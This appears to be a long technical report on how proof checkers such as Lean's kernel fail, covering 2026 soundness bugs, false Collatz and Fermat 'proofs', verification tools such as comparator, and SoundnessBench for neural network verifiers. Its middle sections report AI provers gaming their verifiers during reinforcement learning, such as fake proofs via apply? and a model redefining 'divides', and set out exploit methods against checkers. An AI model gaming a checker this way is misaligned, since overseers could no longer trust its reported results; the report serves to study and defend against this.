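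According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 kept a kernel written in C++ but added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested types and a built-in way to extract parts of a record, and these additions introduced soundness bugs.

According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel in July 2026 with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers fixed eight known faults, each of which could have allowed a false theorem to be accepted.

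Not all eight were equally dangerous. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean is reading the file. A malicious one can tamper with the process that contains the kernel, so it does not need a kernel bug. Users who distrust a proof therefore export it and check the exported data in a fresh process, for example with a tool called comparator. Hulin's bug worked only inside the original process, so it gave an attacker no new abilities. The more serious bugs, including the best-known one, still work when the exported proof is checked.

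### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no marked gaps, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later explained the kernel bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

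1. **Nested types.** Lean users define a type by listing its constructors. A family tree, for instance, might have one constructor, which combines a person's name with a list of smaller family trees. This type is *nested*, because it appears inside another type, the list.
2. **The kernel's rewriting.** To handle a nested type, the kernel generates a specialised copy of the outer type. Here it would produce a separate type, "list of family trees", so that only ordinary definitions remain.
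3. **Phantom parameters.** Many types have parameters, as a list does for the kind of thing it contains. A parameter is *phantom* if no constructor stores anything that mentions it. Imagine a type "length in u" that stores only a number, where u is a label such as "metres". The label is part of the type's name but not of its data.
4. **The missing check.** When the kernel generated its copy, a phantom parameter disappeared, because nothing in the data referred to it. The kernel checked the copy and so never checked what the user had written in that position.
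5. **The exploit.** Kumar's file put an expression with inconsistent types there, which the kernel should have rejected. From the accepted definition the file derived False, and from False it derived the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

An ordinary Lean file cannot do this, because Lean's *front end*, which translates what people write into expressions for the kernel, checks the phantom position. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

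A second checker, nanoda, should have caught the problem because it does check the phantom position. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. An expression such as h.2, which extracts part of a record, also names the type of record h is supposed to be. The older nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's file had an expression with the wrong name in the phantom position, which Lean's kernel did not check, and the older nanoda accepted it.

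Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed the fix, and Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) are also dated 28 July.

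Carneiro's lean4lean has the same bug as the official kernel. Carneiro translated its code for defining types from the C++ version, so both lacked the same check.

Nobody seems to have believed the result for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could find the trick. However, a refutation of a famous conjecture attracts reviewers, and a false proof that some controller never exceeds its speed limit might not, since it would confirm what everyone hoped was true.

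### More faults in August and September

Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models.

The first involves how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal, since its test can miss some equalities. For example, it might confirm that a = b and that b = c, but not that a = c. To save time, the kernel stored positive results in a structure that joined them together, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also accept the third. That was correct, but whether the kernel accepted an equality now depended on which checks had come before. A crafted file used this to define a type whose rules for computing disagreed with its stated type, and derived False from the mismatch.

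Another fault in Lean's kernel allowed data to be extracted from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must forbid this. Otherwise, one proof of "there is a number" could contain 0 and another could contain 1, and because the proofs count as equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel enforced this rule by testing whether an expression was a proof. When it couldn't fully work out the expression's type, it should have rejected the expression, but the test returned "no" and the kernel allowed the extraction.

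The last fault was in the Lean runtime, so reading the kernel's logic would not reveal it. The fuzzing described by kirancodes.me had also found a flaw in the runtime. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing uses it. That counter had 32 bits and could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel keep using an object after its memory had been freed, and use this to prove False.

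| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameter | Accepted the false proof | Checks this position, but an older version had a separate bug | Has the same bug |
| Stored equalities | Accepted | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Data extracted from proofs | Accepted | Accepted | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflowing counter | Accepted, given enough memory | Not affected | Uses the same runtime |

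The same release dealt with GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can, in rare cases, lead Lean to a wrong result. Some official Lean downloads for Linux contained version 6.1.2.

Other false "proofs" bypass the kernel's reasoning. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a very short argument for Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review, and stressed that the kernel was sound. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, whose compiled code did not match its logical definition, according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026).

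Such mismatches matter because Lean can accept the result of running compiled code as part of a proof, which is faster than having the kernel evaluate the definition. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design", since compiled code can call C functions unrelated to the definitions in the proof. Lean4lean does not support the feature, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, avoids it.

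### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic. Paulson acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but argued that Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels. HOL Light's kernel has no built-in notion of family trees or lists. A program outside the kernel constructs each new type from simpler existing things and proves its properties with the kernel's basic rules. If that program omits a check, one of its proofs fails and the user sees an error.

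The Collatz bug directly supports Paulson's case, because it was in kernel code for a feature that HOL Light implements outside its kernel. The faults in stored equalities and in extracting data also support it, since a HOL kernel doesn't evaluate functions when it compares two expressions and has no built-in records. Nor does a HOL kernel need GMP if it derives each sum from the basic rules. A smaller kernel would not have prevented Isabelle's circular definition or the overflowing counter, which is a hazard for any program on that runtime.

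Removing features from the kernel sacrifices speed and compatibility. Lean's kernel has 15 built-in operations on whole numbers, including addition and division. Without them, the number 1,000 is, by definition, 1,000 nested applications of "add one" to zero. Rocq's and Lean's users also want definitions that run as programs, and many existing proofs rely on the kernel to evaluate them. Carneiro considered whether the lean4lean project might lead to changes in Lean's rules, but noted that they would place a heavy burden on existing users and did not recommend them.

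De Moura instead concluded that there should be several independent kernels, tested against each other. The postmortem argues that checking with a second kernel still works, since an invalid proof needed two distinct bugs to get past both, but that users need current versions of both. After the incident, Lean's developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

The Lean kernel arena is a website that compares kernels by running them on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs. Anyone can submit one. According to Lean's slides of June 2026, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". One entry, kiota, is a Rust kernel whose developer wrote it from scratch instead of adapting nanoda. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page lists 242 correct verdicts, no incorrect ones, and five tests without a verdict. Kiota took about 37 minutes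 to check Mathlib.

On the Collatz file, de Moura's remedy worked only for users who had updated nanoda in the previous week. The way it failed is also worrying, because if a kernel doesn't check a position, an attacker can put anything there, including an exploit for another checker. The two bugs did not have to be similar. An attacker with a capable AI model can look for a separate bug in every checker on the list, and each missing check makes it easier to combine the exploits in one file.

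The table also shows that checkers written by different people can share bugs. Lean4lean shared one because its developer had copied the design. Nanoda accepted the false proof that extracted data, even though it isn't a port of the C++ code. Adding a third or fourth checker therefore helps most when it works differently from the others. The later section on comparing tools covers how often independently written programs make the same mistake.

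Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates each of Lean's complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checks the translation. The official kernel stays unchanged, but it is no longer the only check on these definitions, where many of the bugs have been. The tool caught both exploits of the stored equalities.

Looking at a definition in a different form can be enough to expose a flaw. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that if you write the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean's front end reports an error before the kernel sees it. A program could run this check on every definition in a large proof. Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, disagree about how long such defences will hold, and have bet $256 on it. Max expects that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof with a hidden flaw will pass comparator and survive at least 48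 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. Thomas expects more soundness bugs, but thinks that exploits are brittle and that experts with enough ways to inspect a proof will find the flaw sooner.

For now, someone who receives a Lean proof from an untrusted source should export it and check it with at least the newest versions of the official kernel and nanoda. When a soundness bug is found, they should recheck important proofs with the corrected versions. Rechecking a proof object takes little work because nobody has to search for the proof again.

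### Proving the checker correct

The previous section described a certificate checker with its own correctness proof. Three projects attempt the same for proof assistants.

Carneiro's lean4lean is a proof checker for Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because it is written in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove theorems about it. Carneiro defined the rules of Lean's logic mathematically, then set out to prove that the program accepts an expression only if the rules allow it.

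Carneiro found a bug long before the attempt was complete, after failing to prove a theorem about a number that Lean stores with each expression. The number helps Lean decide whether the expression contains variables, so that it can skip work when there are none. It has a fixed size. If an expression was so deeply nested that the number overflowed, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". Carneiro calls this the worst possible answer because it turns on every shortcut. The kernel could then miss a variable in an expression about 16.8 million levels deep, which could lead to a contradiction. Testers would be unlikely to try such an input.

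The developers changed Lean so that it now crashes in this situation, which stops the attack. But Carneiro's proof still depends on an assumption about the stored number that is false in Lean's logic, even though no running program can reach the inputs where the assumption fails.

Carneiro has proved that the main functions for computing and comparing types are correct, except in cases that involve inductive types (those defined by constructors) or extracting record fields. The code for adding new definitions is also unproved. The Collatz bug was in the handling of inductive types, so the finished part of the proof could not have caught it. A serious attempt to prove the rest probably would have, because the missing check would have made one step impossible to prove.

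The proof about the main functions relies on several unproved conjectures, one of which is that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro had earlier published a proof of this conjecture and then found an error in it, but still believes the conjecture is true. The argument that Lean's rules are consistent does not depend on it.

Similarly, MetaRocq provides a definition of Rocq's logic and a verified checker, both written in Rocq. It has also found a bug in the official system. MetaRocq's proof assumes that evaluating any well-typed expression eventually stops. Carneiro could not assume this for Lean, where it is false. Lean4lean instead gives up after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, and its theorems establish only that it is right whenever it accepts.

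Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, and Kumar, who published the Collatz file, is one of its authors. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Candle produces only theorems that are true in the standard interpretation of its logic. The proof extends to the machine code because Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler and memory manager. Provided that the processor works as described, this rules out faults such as an overflowing counter in the runtime, which a proof about lean4lean's source code would not cover. The proof was feasible partly because HOL Light's core is so small, which is another argument for Paulson's position. But Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so a Lean user cannot simply pass a Lean proof to it.

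### The limit that Gödel found

Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem (1931) that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Lean includes basic arithmetic, so if it is consistent, nobody can use Lean alone to prove that its rules never lead to False.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. A buggy kernel might also accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. It helps to check the correctness proof with a different program, or to write it in a different system, as the Candle project did with HOL4.

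Two useful results are still possible despite Gödel's theorem. The first, which lean4lean aims to prove, is that a program follows its rules, meaning that it accepts an expression only if the rules of the logic allow it. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out because the proof does not have to show that the rules are consistent. The second is *relative consistency*, which means that the rules are consistent if some other system is. Carneiro proved this for an earlier version of Lean's logic. The other system was ZFC, the standard set theory, with extra axioms asserting that certain extremely large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Lean 4 has since changed the rules for nested types and records, so that proof no longer applies to it directly.

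Candle's proof likewise assumes a set theory strong enough to interpret its logic. Each step replaces trust in one system with trust in another, and the chain has to end in axioms that people accept without proof. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, whereas programmers found eight soundness faults in Lean in a month. De Moura's postmortem attributes the Collatz bug to Lean's implementation rather than its theory, and the August reports also describe coding errors. For users worried about false proofs, the code is therefore a much greater risk than the axioms.

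## Accepting proofs written by AI systems

People who write Lean proofs usually want their theorems to be true, and most would report a bug that let a false one through. An AI prover, by contrast, learns through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. In each round, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored higher than others for the same theorem.

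Even rare bugs in a proof checker are worth finding when a model is trained on its results. If one attempt in 10,000 triggers a bug, a person might never encounter it, but a round of 8,192 attempts has a 56% chance of triggering it at least once. When a theorem is too hard for the model, that attempt may be the only one of its 32 attempts at the theorem to receive a reward, so training reinforces it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the model receives the same reward for a valid proof as for an invalid one that the checker accepts.

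### A proof that Lean never checked

DeepSeek announced in April 2025 that its prover had solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Within a day, users of the Lean community's forum raised doubts in a thread started by Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. One user noticed that both proofs in the paper's appendix relied on the command *apply?* and otherwise proved almost nothing. Another pointed out that a proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

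The command searches Lean's library for a result that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns about this. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, did not:

1. *apply?* inserted a special kind of *sorry* that Lean reserves for places where it has already reported an error. But it had not reported one.
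2. The proof also contained a mistake about *universe levels*, the labels Lean uses to keep track of how large types are. Lean detected the mistake and prepared an error message.
3. Lean hides messages that contain the special *sorry*, so it hid this one.
4. The mistake still stopped Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never sent it to the kernel, and never reached the code that warns about *sorry*.

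As a result, Lean processed the file without errors or warnings but did not add the theorem. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user interface bug and not a soundness bug, because no later proof could use the missing theorem. The bug still affected a training program that relied on Lean's messages to check proofs.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs, two of them for PutnamBench problems. Some standard checks missed them. One user reran DeepSeek's solutions to another benchmark, miniF2F, and at first reported no problems, although one solution was fake. The tool lean4checker, which passes a file's compiled theorems through the kernel again, also found nothing wrong, because the missing theorem was not among them. A program for grading students' homework caught the trick and returned the message "Declaration not found in submission".

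Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed this form of the bug before DeepSeek published its results, and version 4.20.0 fixed a variant. But updating Lean doesn't help if the program that counts successes doesn't check proofs carefully. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) ran the smaller DeepSeek prover in Lean 4.15.0, which does add the theorem but records that it depends on *sorry*. Some fake proofs still compiled and passed the usual scan for *sorry*, so Vamshi and Yang used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. The table shows how many of PutnamBench's 659 problems the prover appeared to solve before and after this audit.

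| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent attempts, most of the apparent gain from making four times as many attempts came from fake proofs. The tree search produced more fake proofs, and it uses Lean's acceptances to decide which proof plans to develop further. However, each figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the extra fakes to the search. The same audit found no such fakes from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover.

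### A sudden jump in the pass rate

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Meituan caught their model cheating during training. Around step 80, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply. Their software had checked only that the file compiled and that the wording of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file because it needed to add helper lemmas.

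They identified nine kinds of cheating. Some were crude, such as declaring "False" as an axiom or making Lean stop processing the file before it reached the theorem. Others kept the theorem's wording but changed what the words meant. For example, one competition problem asks for a proof that a non-empty set S of positive whole numbers contains every positive whole number, given that whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025^n − 15^n. A fake solution redefined "divides" so that every number divides every other. Since S has at least one member, it must then contain every positive whole number, and the proof takes only a few lines. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because it is valid under the new definition, but it doesn't prove the original theorem.

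The team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with the original problem, added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | With the loophole (step 100) | After the repair (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and unchanged theorem | 999 | 702 |
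| Both of these and the parser | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model solved almost everything by the old measure but produced far fewer valid proofs. The repair reduced cheating, but 203 of the repaired model's 702 apparent successes still failed the parser. The nine categories came from tricks that this model had found, and another model may find tricks that fit none of them.

### Testing the reward before training

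In both cases, people discovered the flaw only after a model had learned to exploit it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing the programs that give rewards with many deliberately faulty answers before training begins. The study covered reward checkers for arithmetic answers, *tool calls* (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and short Python functions. For each kind, Ray wrote a strict checker and one with planted bugs, and ran both on the same answers. Any answer that only the buggy version accepts points to a flaw.

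| Task | Examples of planted bugs | Wrong answers accepted by the buggy checker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number anywhere in the text; accepts near misses | 83% |
| Tool calls | Checks that fields exist but not what they contain; ignores duplicate fields | 87% |
| Python functions | Runs only the tests that the model can see; accepts printed text in place of a returned value | 56% |

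These are averages over ten runs, in which the strict checkers accepted no wrong answers. Ray also added the fixes one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the error rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. For Python, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

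A simple search program then chose among answer templates, guided only by the reward. With the buggy arithmetic checker, it ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of its answers. In a separate test, random trials found an exploit within two queries 94 times out of 100, and always within four.

The percentages are weak evidence of how common such flaws are, because Ray planted the bugs and designed wrong answers to trigger them. Ray also did not train a language model. In a smaller test of existing software, the open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. Whether that counts as a bug depends on the rules of the task. Another program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse them. A low error rate therefore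 means little unless the tester also reports how many answers the checker could parse.

Developers can also look for verifier flaws during training. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) suggested adding "canaries", theorems known to be false, to the training problems, so that any accepted proof of one exposes a flaw. Jason Rute replied that a model may not seriously attempt a blatantly false theorem. GasStationManager worried that discarding the models caught this way might leave those that had learned to avoid the canaries.

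Rute proposed using a fast check during training and a stricter one for published results. That would protect readers, but the model could still learn tricks that the fast check misses, as happened at Meituan. Rute also recommended regularly running the strict check on samples from training, which would reveal the problem sooner.

### The acceptance procedure

People who receive an AI-written proof usually have no control over how the model was trained. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends comparator, a program by Lean's developers that automates most of the following steps.

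1. **Write the theorem in a trusted file.** The recipient states the theorem, with its proof left blank, before running any part of the submission. This gives the later steps something to compare with, so that the prover can't substitute an easier theorem. The file itself has to be right, though. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found 398 machine-certified defects in widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, including false and vacuous theorems.

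2. **Build the submission in a sandbox.** A metaprogram in the submission could rewrite the trusted file or damage the computer. Comparator restricts where the submission can write while it builds.

3. **Export the proof as plain data.** Lean's compiled files are copies of what was in memory, and a program that loads one has to trust its contents. Exporting to text and reading the text back rebuilds each expression from legitimate parts, which removes malformed objects.

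4. **Compare the statement and the axioms.** Comparator checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, match the trusted file. This catches the redefinition of "divides", which compilation cannot. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones in Lean's logic. An unfinished proof shows up here as an extra axiom called sorryAx.

5. **Recheck the proof in a fresh process.** The kernel checks the exported proof in a process that has never run the submission's code. This catches theorems that a metaprogram slipped into Lean without a kernel check, and attacks on the process that contained the kernel.

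6. **Recheck it with a current, independent kernel.** Comparator can also run nanoda if the user switches this on. This can catch a proof that exploits a bug in the official kernel, but as the Collatz case showed, nanoda has to be up to date.

Some challenges require the prover to supply a definition as well as a proof. The automatic comparison is then not enough, and a person or another program has to check the definition. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in the index of Lean packages, gives an example in which the prover is supposed to replace P with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to P. A submission could instead define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial.

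### SafeVerify and comparator

SafeVerify, an earlier tool by GasStationManager, also compares a submission with a trusted file, replays the proofs through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. The main difference is that SafeVerify, according to Reservoir, takes two compiled Lean files, whereas comparator builds the submission itself in a sandbox and works from exported text.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) used a flaw in Lean's kernel to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, but Hanson used a metaprogram to place a negative number, −4,294,967,296, where the kernel expected a natural number. The kernel's fast arithmetic was not designed for negative numbers, so the kernel accepted both that this number was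 not at most 2^63 − 1 and that it was not greater than 2^63 − 1. Hanson derived the theorem from this contradiction, and the list of axioms the proof used showed nothing unusual.

The compiled file preserved the malformed number, so lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the exploit. In the exported text, the malformed number became the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the proof no longer worked.

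GasStationManager changed SafeVerify within hours to reject the kind of unsafe definition Hanson had used. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, replied that attackers could almost certainly build similar exploits by altering compiled files directly. He said the only consistent defence was not to load such files. Comparator is therefore the better choice for proofs from untrusted sources. SafeVerify remains useful against the simpler tricks provers have learned in training.

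### "Fermat in the margin"

Lean can accept the result of running compiled code as part of a proof, and it records that result as an axiom. Its documentation calls this *native evaluation*. Native evaluation also has legitimate uses. GasStationManager found it in 11 of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, one of which used it only to count the elements of a small set.

Lean lets programmers attach different code to a definition, usually to make it faster, and does not check that the code matches the definition. A user in Hanson's thread defined a constant as "true" and attached code that returns "false". The kernel proves that the constant is true and native evaluation proves that it is false, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

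In the Fermat case that Trail of Bits published in September 2026, nobody had to attach any code, because the mismatch was in Lean's own library. The company used a low-level string function to request a one-byte slice of the text "a truly marvelous proof" at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the text.

| How Lean evaluates the function | Result |
|---|---|
| From its logical definition | The empty string |
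| By running the compiled code | The whole text |

The proof used both results to conclude that the empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction. Lean's editor marked the proof as checked, but the axiom listing included the three standard axioms and a fourth whose name contained "native_decide", the command for native evaluation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

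That fix doesn't make native evaluation safe for untrusted proofs, because an author can still attach misleading code to a definition. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside certain vetted tools, but lean4checker and comparator cannot check proofs that use it, since they have no access to the compiler. The recipient can reject the proof or ask for a version in which the kernel does the calculation. Such a version should be easy to produce for many AI proofs, such as an example in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that uses native evaluation to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24.

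The kernel itself was at fault in the bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lean fixed in version 4.32.1. Only a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and an axiom listing printed in that process would be weak evidence that a proof is valid. Checking the exported proof in a fresh process defeats this attack, but it would not make the Fermat proof valid, because that proof depends on an extra axiom wherever it runs. Catching both problems requires checking the exported proof in a fresh process and examining the axioms it depends on.

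The next table shows how each check responds to four of the tricks in this section.

| Trick | Compiling without warnings | Axiom listing | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *apply?* in Lean 4.9.0 | Passes | Fails, since no theorem exists | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Redefined "divides" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Malformed number | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passed until January 2026 | Fails |
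| String mismatch | Passes | Fails | Cannot check | Fails | Fails |

For the first two tricks, the results for SafeVerify and comparator follow from the tools' rules, not from reported tests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the *apply?* bug among the problems comparator does not address. That looks mistaken, because comparator must find the named theorem in a submission before approving the submission, and here there was no theorem to find.

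### The procedure in use

Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers routinely uses this procedure. Its problems are hard theorems, most of which already have a known informal proof. Solutions must pass comparator to be accepted, and they are not graded on readability or style.

The procedure matters most for proofs that are too long to read. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. To accept it, someone would need to read very little beyond a short trusted file. Hanson's thread contains a suitable one, with four imports, one line of set-up and the theorem with its proof left blank. The reader would check that the library's definition of the theorem matches Fermat's claim, and comparator would check that the 13 million lines prove that statement from the three standard axioms. With nanoda switched on, both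 kernels would have to accept every step. A version of the string trick anywhere in the proof would show up as a fourth axiom.

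## Testing a verifier on false properties with known answers

Most of the fastest neural network verifiers supply no certificate by default, so users have to judge them by their record. A record on ordinary problems is weak evidence, because nobody knows the right answers to the hard ones. Testers can instead build a network that violates a property at an input they have chosen, then run the verifier on that property. A correct verifier may find the violation or stop without a result, but one that reports "verified" has a bug.

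### Why ordinary benchmarks miss false proofs

In VNN-COMP, a false proof loses points only if another tool produces a counterexample. Otherwise it earns as much as a correct proof.

Zhou and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 competition, in which the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the properties. Marabou returned "verified" for all of them, the same result as a program that always gives that answer. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

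The design of the benchmark made such an error hard to notice. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its designers ran an *attack*, a search for misclassified inputs, on each image and removed most of the images for which it succeeded. They also removed the images that were easy to verify. The remaining 200 problems were good for comparing how powerful tools are, but few if any had a known violation, and according to the benchmark's description, it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

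Restoring the removed images would help only a little, because many verifiers run an attack before they start on a proof. If the attack succeeds, the tool reports "falsified", and the code that computes bounds and splits regions never runs. Testing that code requires a counterexample that attacks miss.

### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to contain such counterexamples. Its 26 small networks classify random numbers instead of real images, and the team made each network in five steps.

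1. **Draw the data.** They drew 20 points with coordinates between −1 and 1 and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. Around each point is a box of allowed inputs, which extends by 0.2 or 0.5 in every coordinate, depending on the network. No two boxes overlap. The property is that every input in a box gets the same label as the point at its centre.
2. **Choose the counterexamples.** For ten of the points, they picked a random input x\* near a corner of the box and assigned it the wrong label.
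3. **Train the network to get x\* wrong.** The first training objective is a penalty of max(0, f_right(x\*) − f_wrong(x\*) + 0.01), where f_right and f_wrong are the scores of the two labels. The penalty disappears once the wrong label leads by 0.01. A bigger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
4. **Train the network to get everything else right.** The second objective is *adversarial training*. In each round, an attack searches the boxes for the inputs on which the network does worst, and training corrects the network on those inputs.
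5. **Attack the finished network.** The team used projected gradient descent, which moves an input step by step in the direction that most increases the error. They ran it from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and then ran AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. They kept a planted counterexample only if the attacks found no violation in its box.

As intended, the networks misclassified all 260 planted inputs, and the attacks failed to find 206 of them. The benchmark also includes the 260 boxes without a planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

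The two training objectives conflicted, because correcting the network on one input often undid earlier corrections. The team therefore trained on the inputs found in the previous 300 rounds as well as the current one. In experiments with one network design, training on only the last ten rounds left no counterexamples hidden. With 300 rounds, the average number that stayed hidden was between 5.8 and 10 out of ten. Without the limit on the wrong label's lead, the average was at most 1.2.

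### What the tests found

The team gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. Two of the verifiers can split either on neurons or on inputs, so the team tested them both ways. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not handle the vision transformers, which account for 20 of the 206 false properties.

| Tool | False properties tested | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | Two networks with average pooling |
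| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | The same two |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | Two vision transformers and one network with tanh activations |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the bug mentioned in the first section, which was in their shared library, auto_LiRPA. An *average pooling* layer slides a window over a grid of numbers and outputs the average at each position. The size of the window is the *kernel size*, and the distance it moves each time is the *stride*. By default, PyTorch sets the stride equal to the kernel size, so the windows sit side by side, but the user can choose a different stride. Auto_LiRPA assumed that the two were always equal.

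Suppose an averaging window covers two numbers and moves one position at a time. For the inputs u, v and w, the layer outputs (u + v)/2 and (v + w)/2. Changing v changes both outputs, which can't happen when windows don't overlap. Bounds based on the wrong stride describe a different layer and may exclude values that the real network can reach. The error would not have affected networks with the usual setting.

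Marabou's 2023 version "verified" 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers, and it had made similar errors in the competition. Its developers suspect that the errors come from its link to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, but it no longer accepts vision transformers, so the benchmark can't be used to check whether the fault that caused the errors on them remains.

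### How large a bug has to be

Zhou and colleagues also planted their own bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and tested the tools on four networks with one convolutional layer. One bug shrank the input range and the bounds inside the network. The tools gave no false proofs until the bug shrank these by at least 26%, and on one network by about 50%. The other bug discarded a random share of the new regions at each split. The first false proof appeared only when the bug discarded between 38% and 45% of them.

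SoundnessBench would therefore probably miss the bug imagined in the first section, which lost one region in a million. This is likely because these networks are hard to verify. Even a tool that loses a tenth of the regions can't finish the rest in 100 seconds, so it reports "inconclusive" and passes the test.

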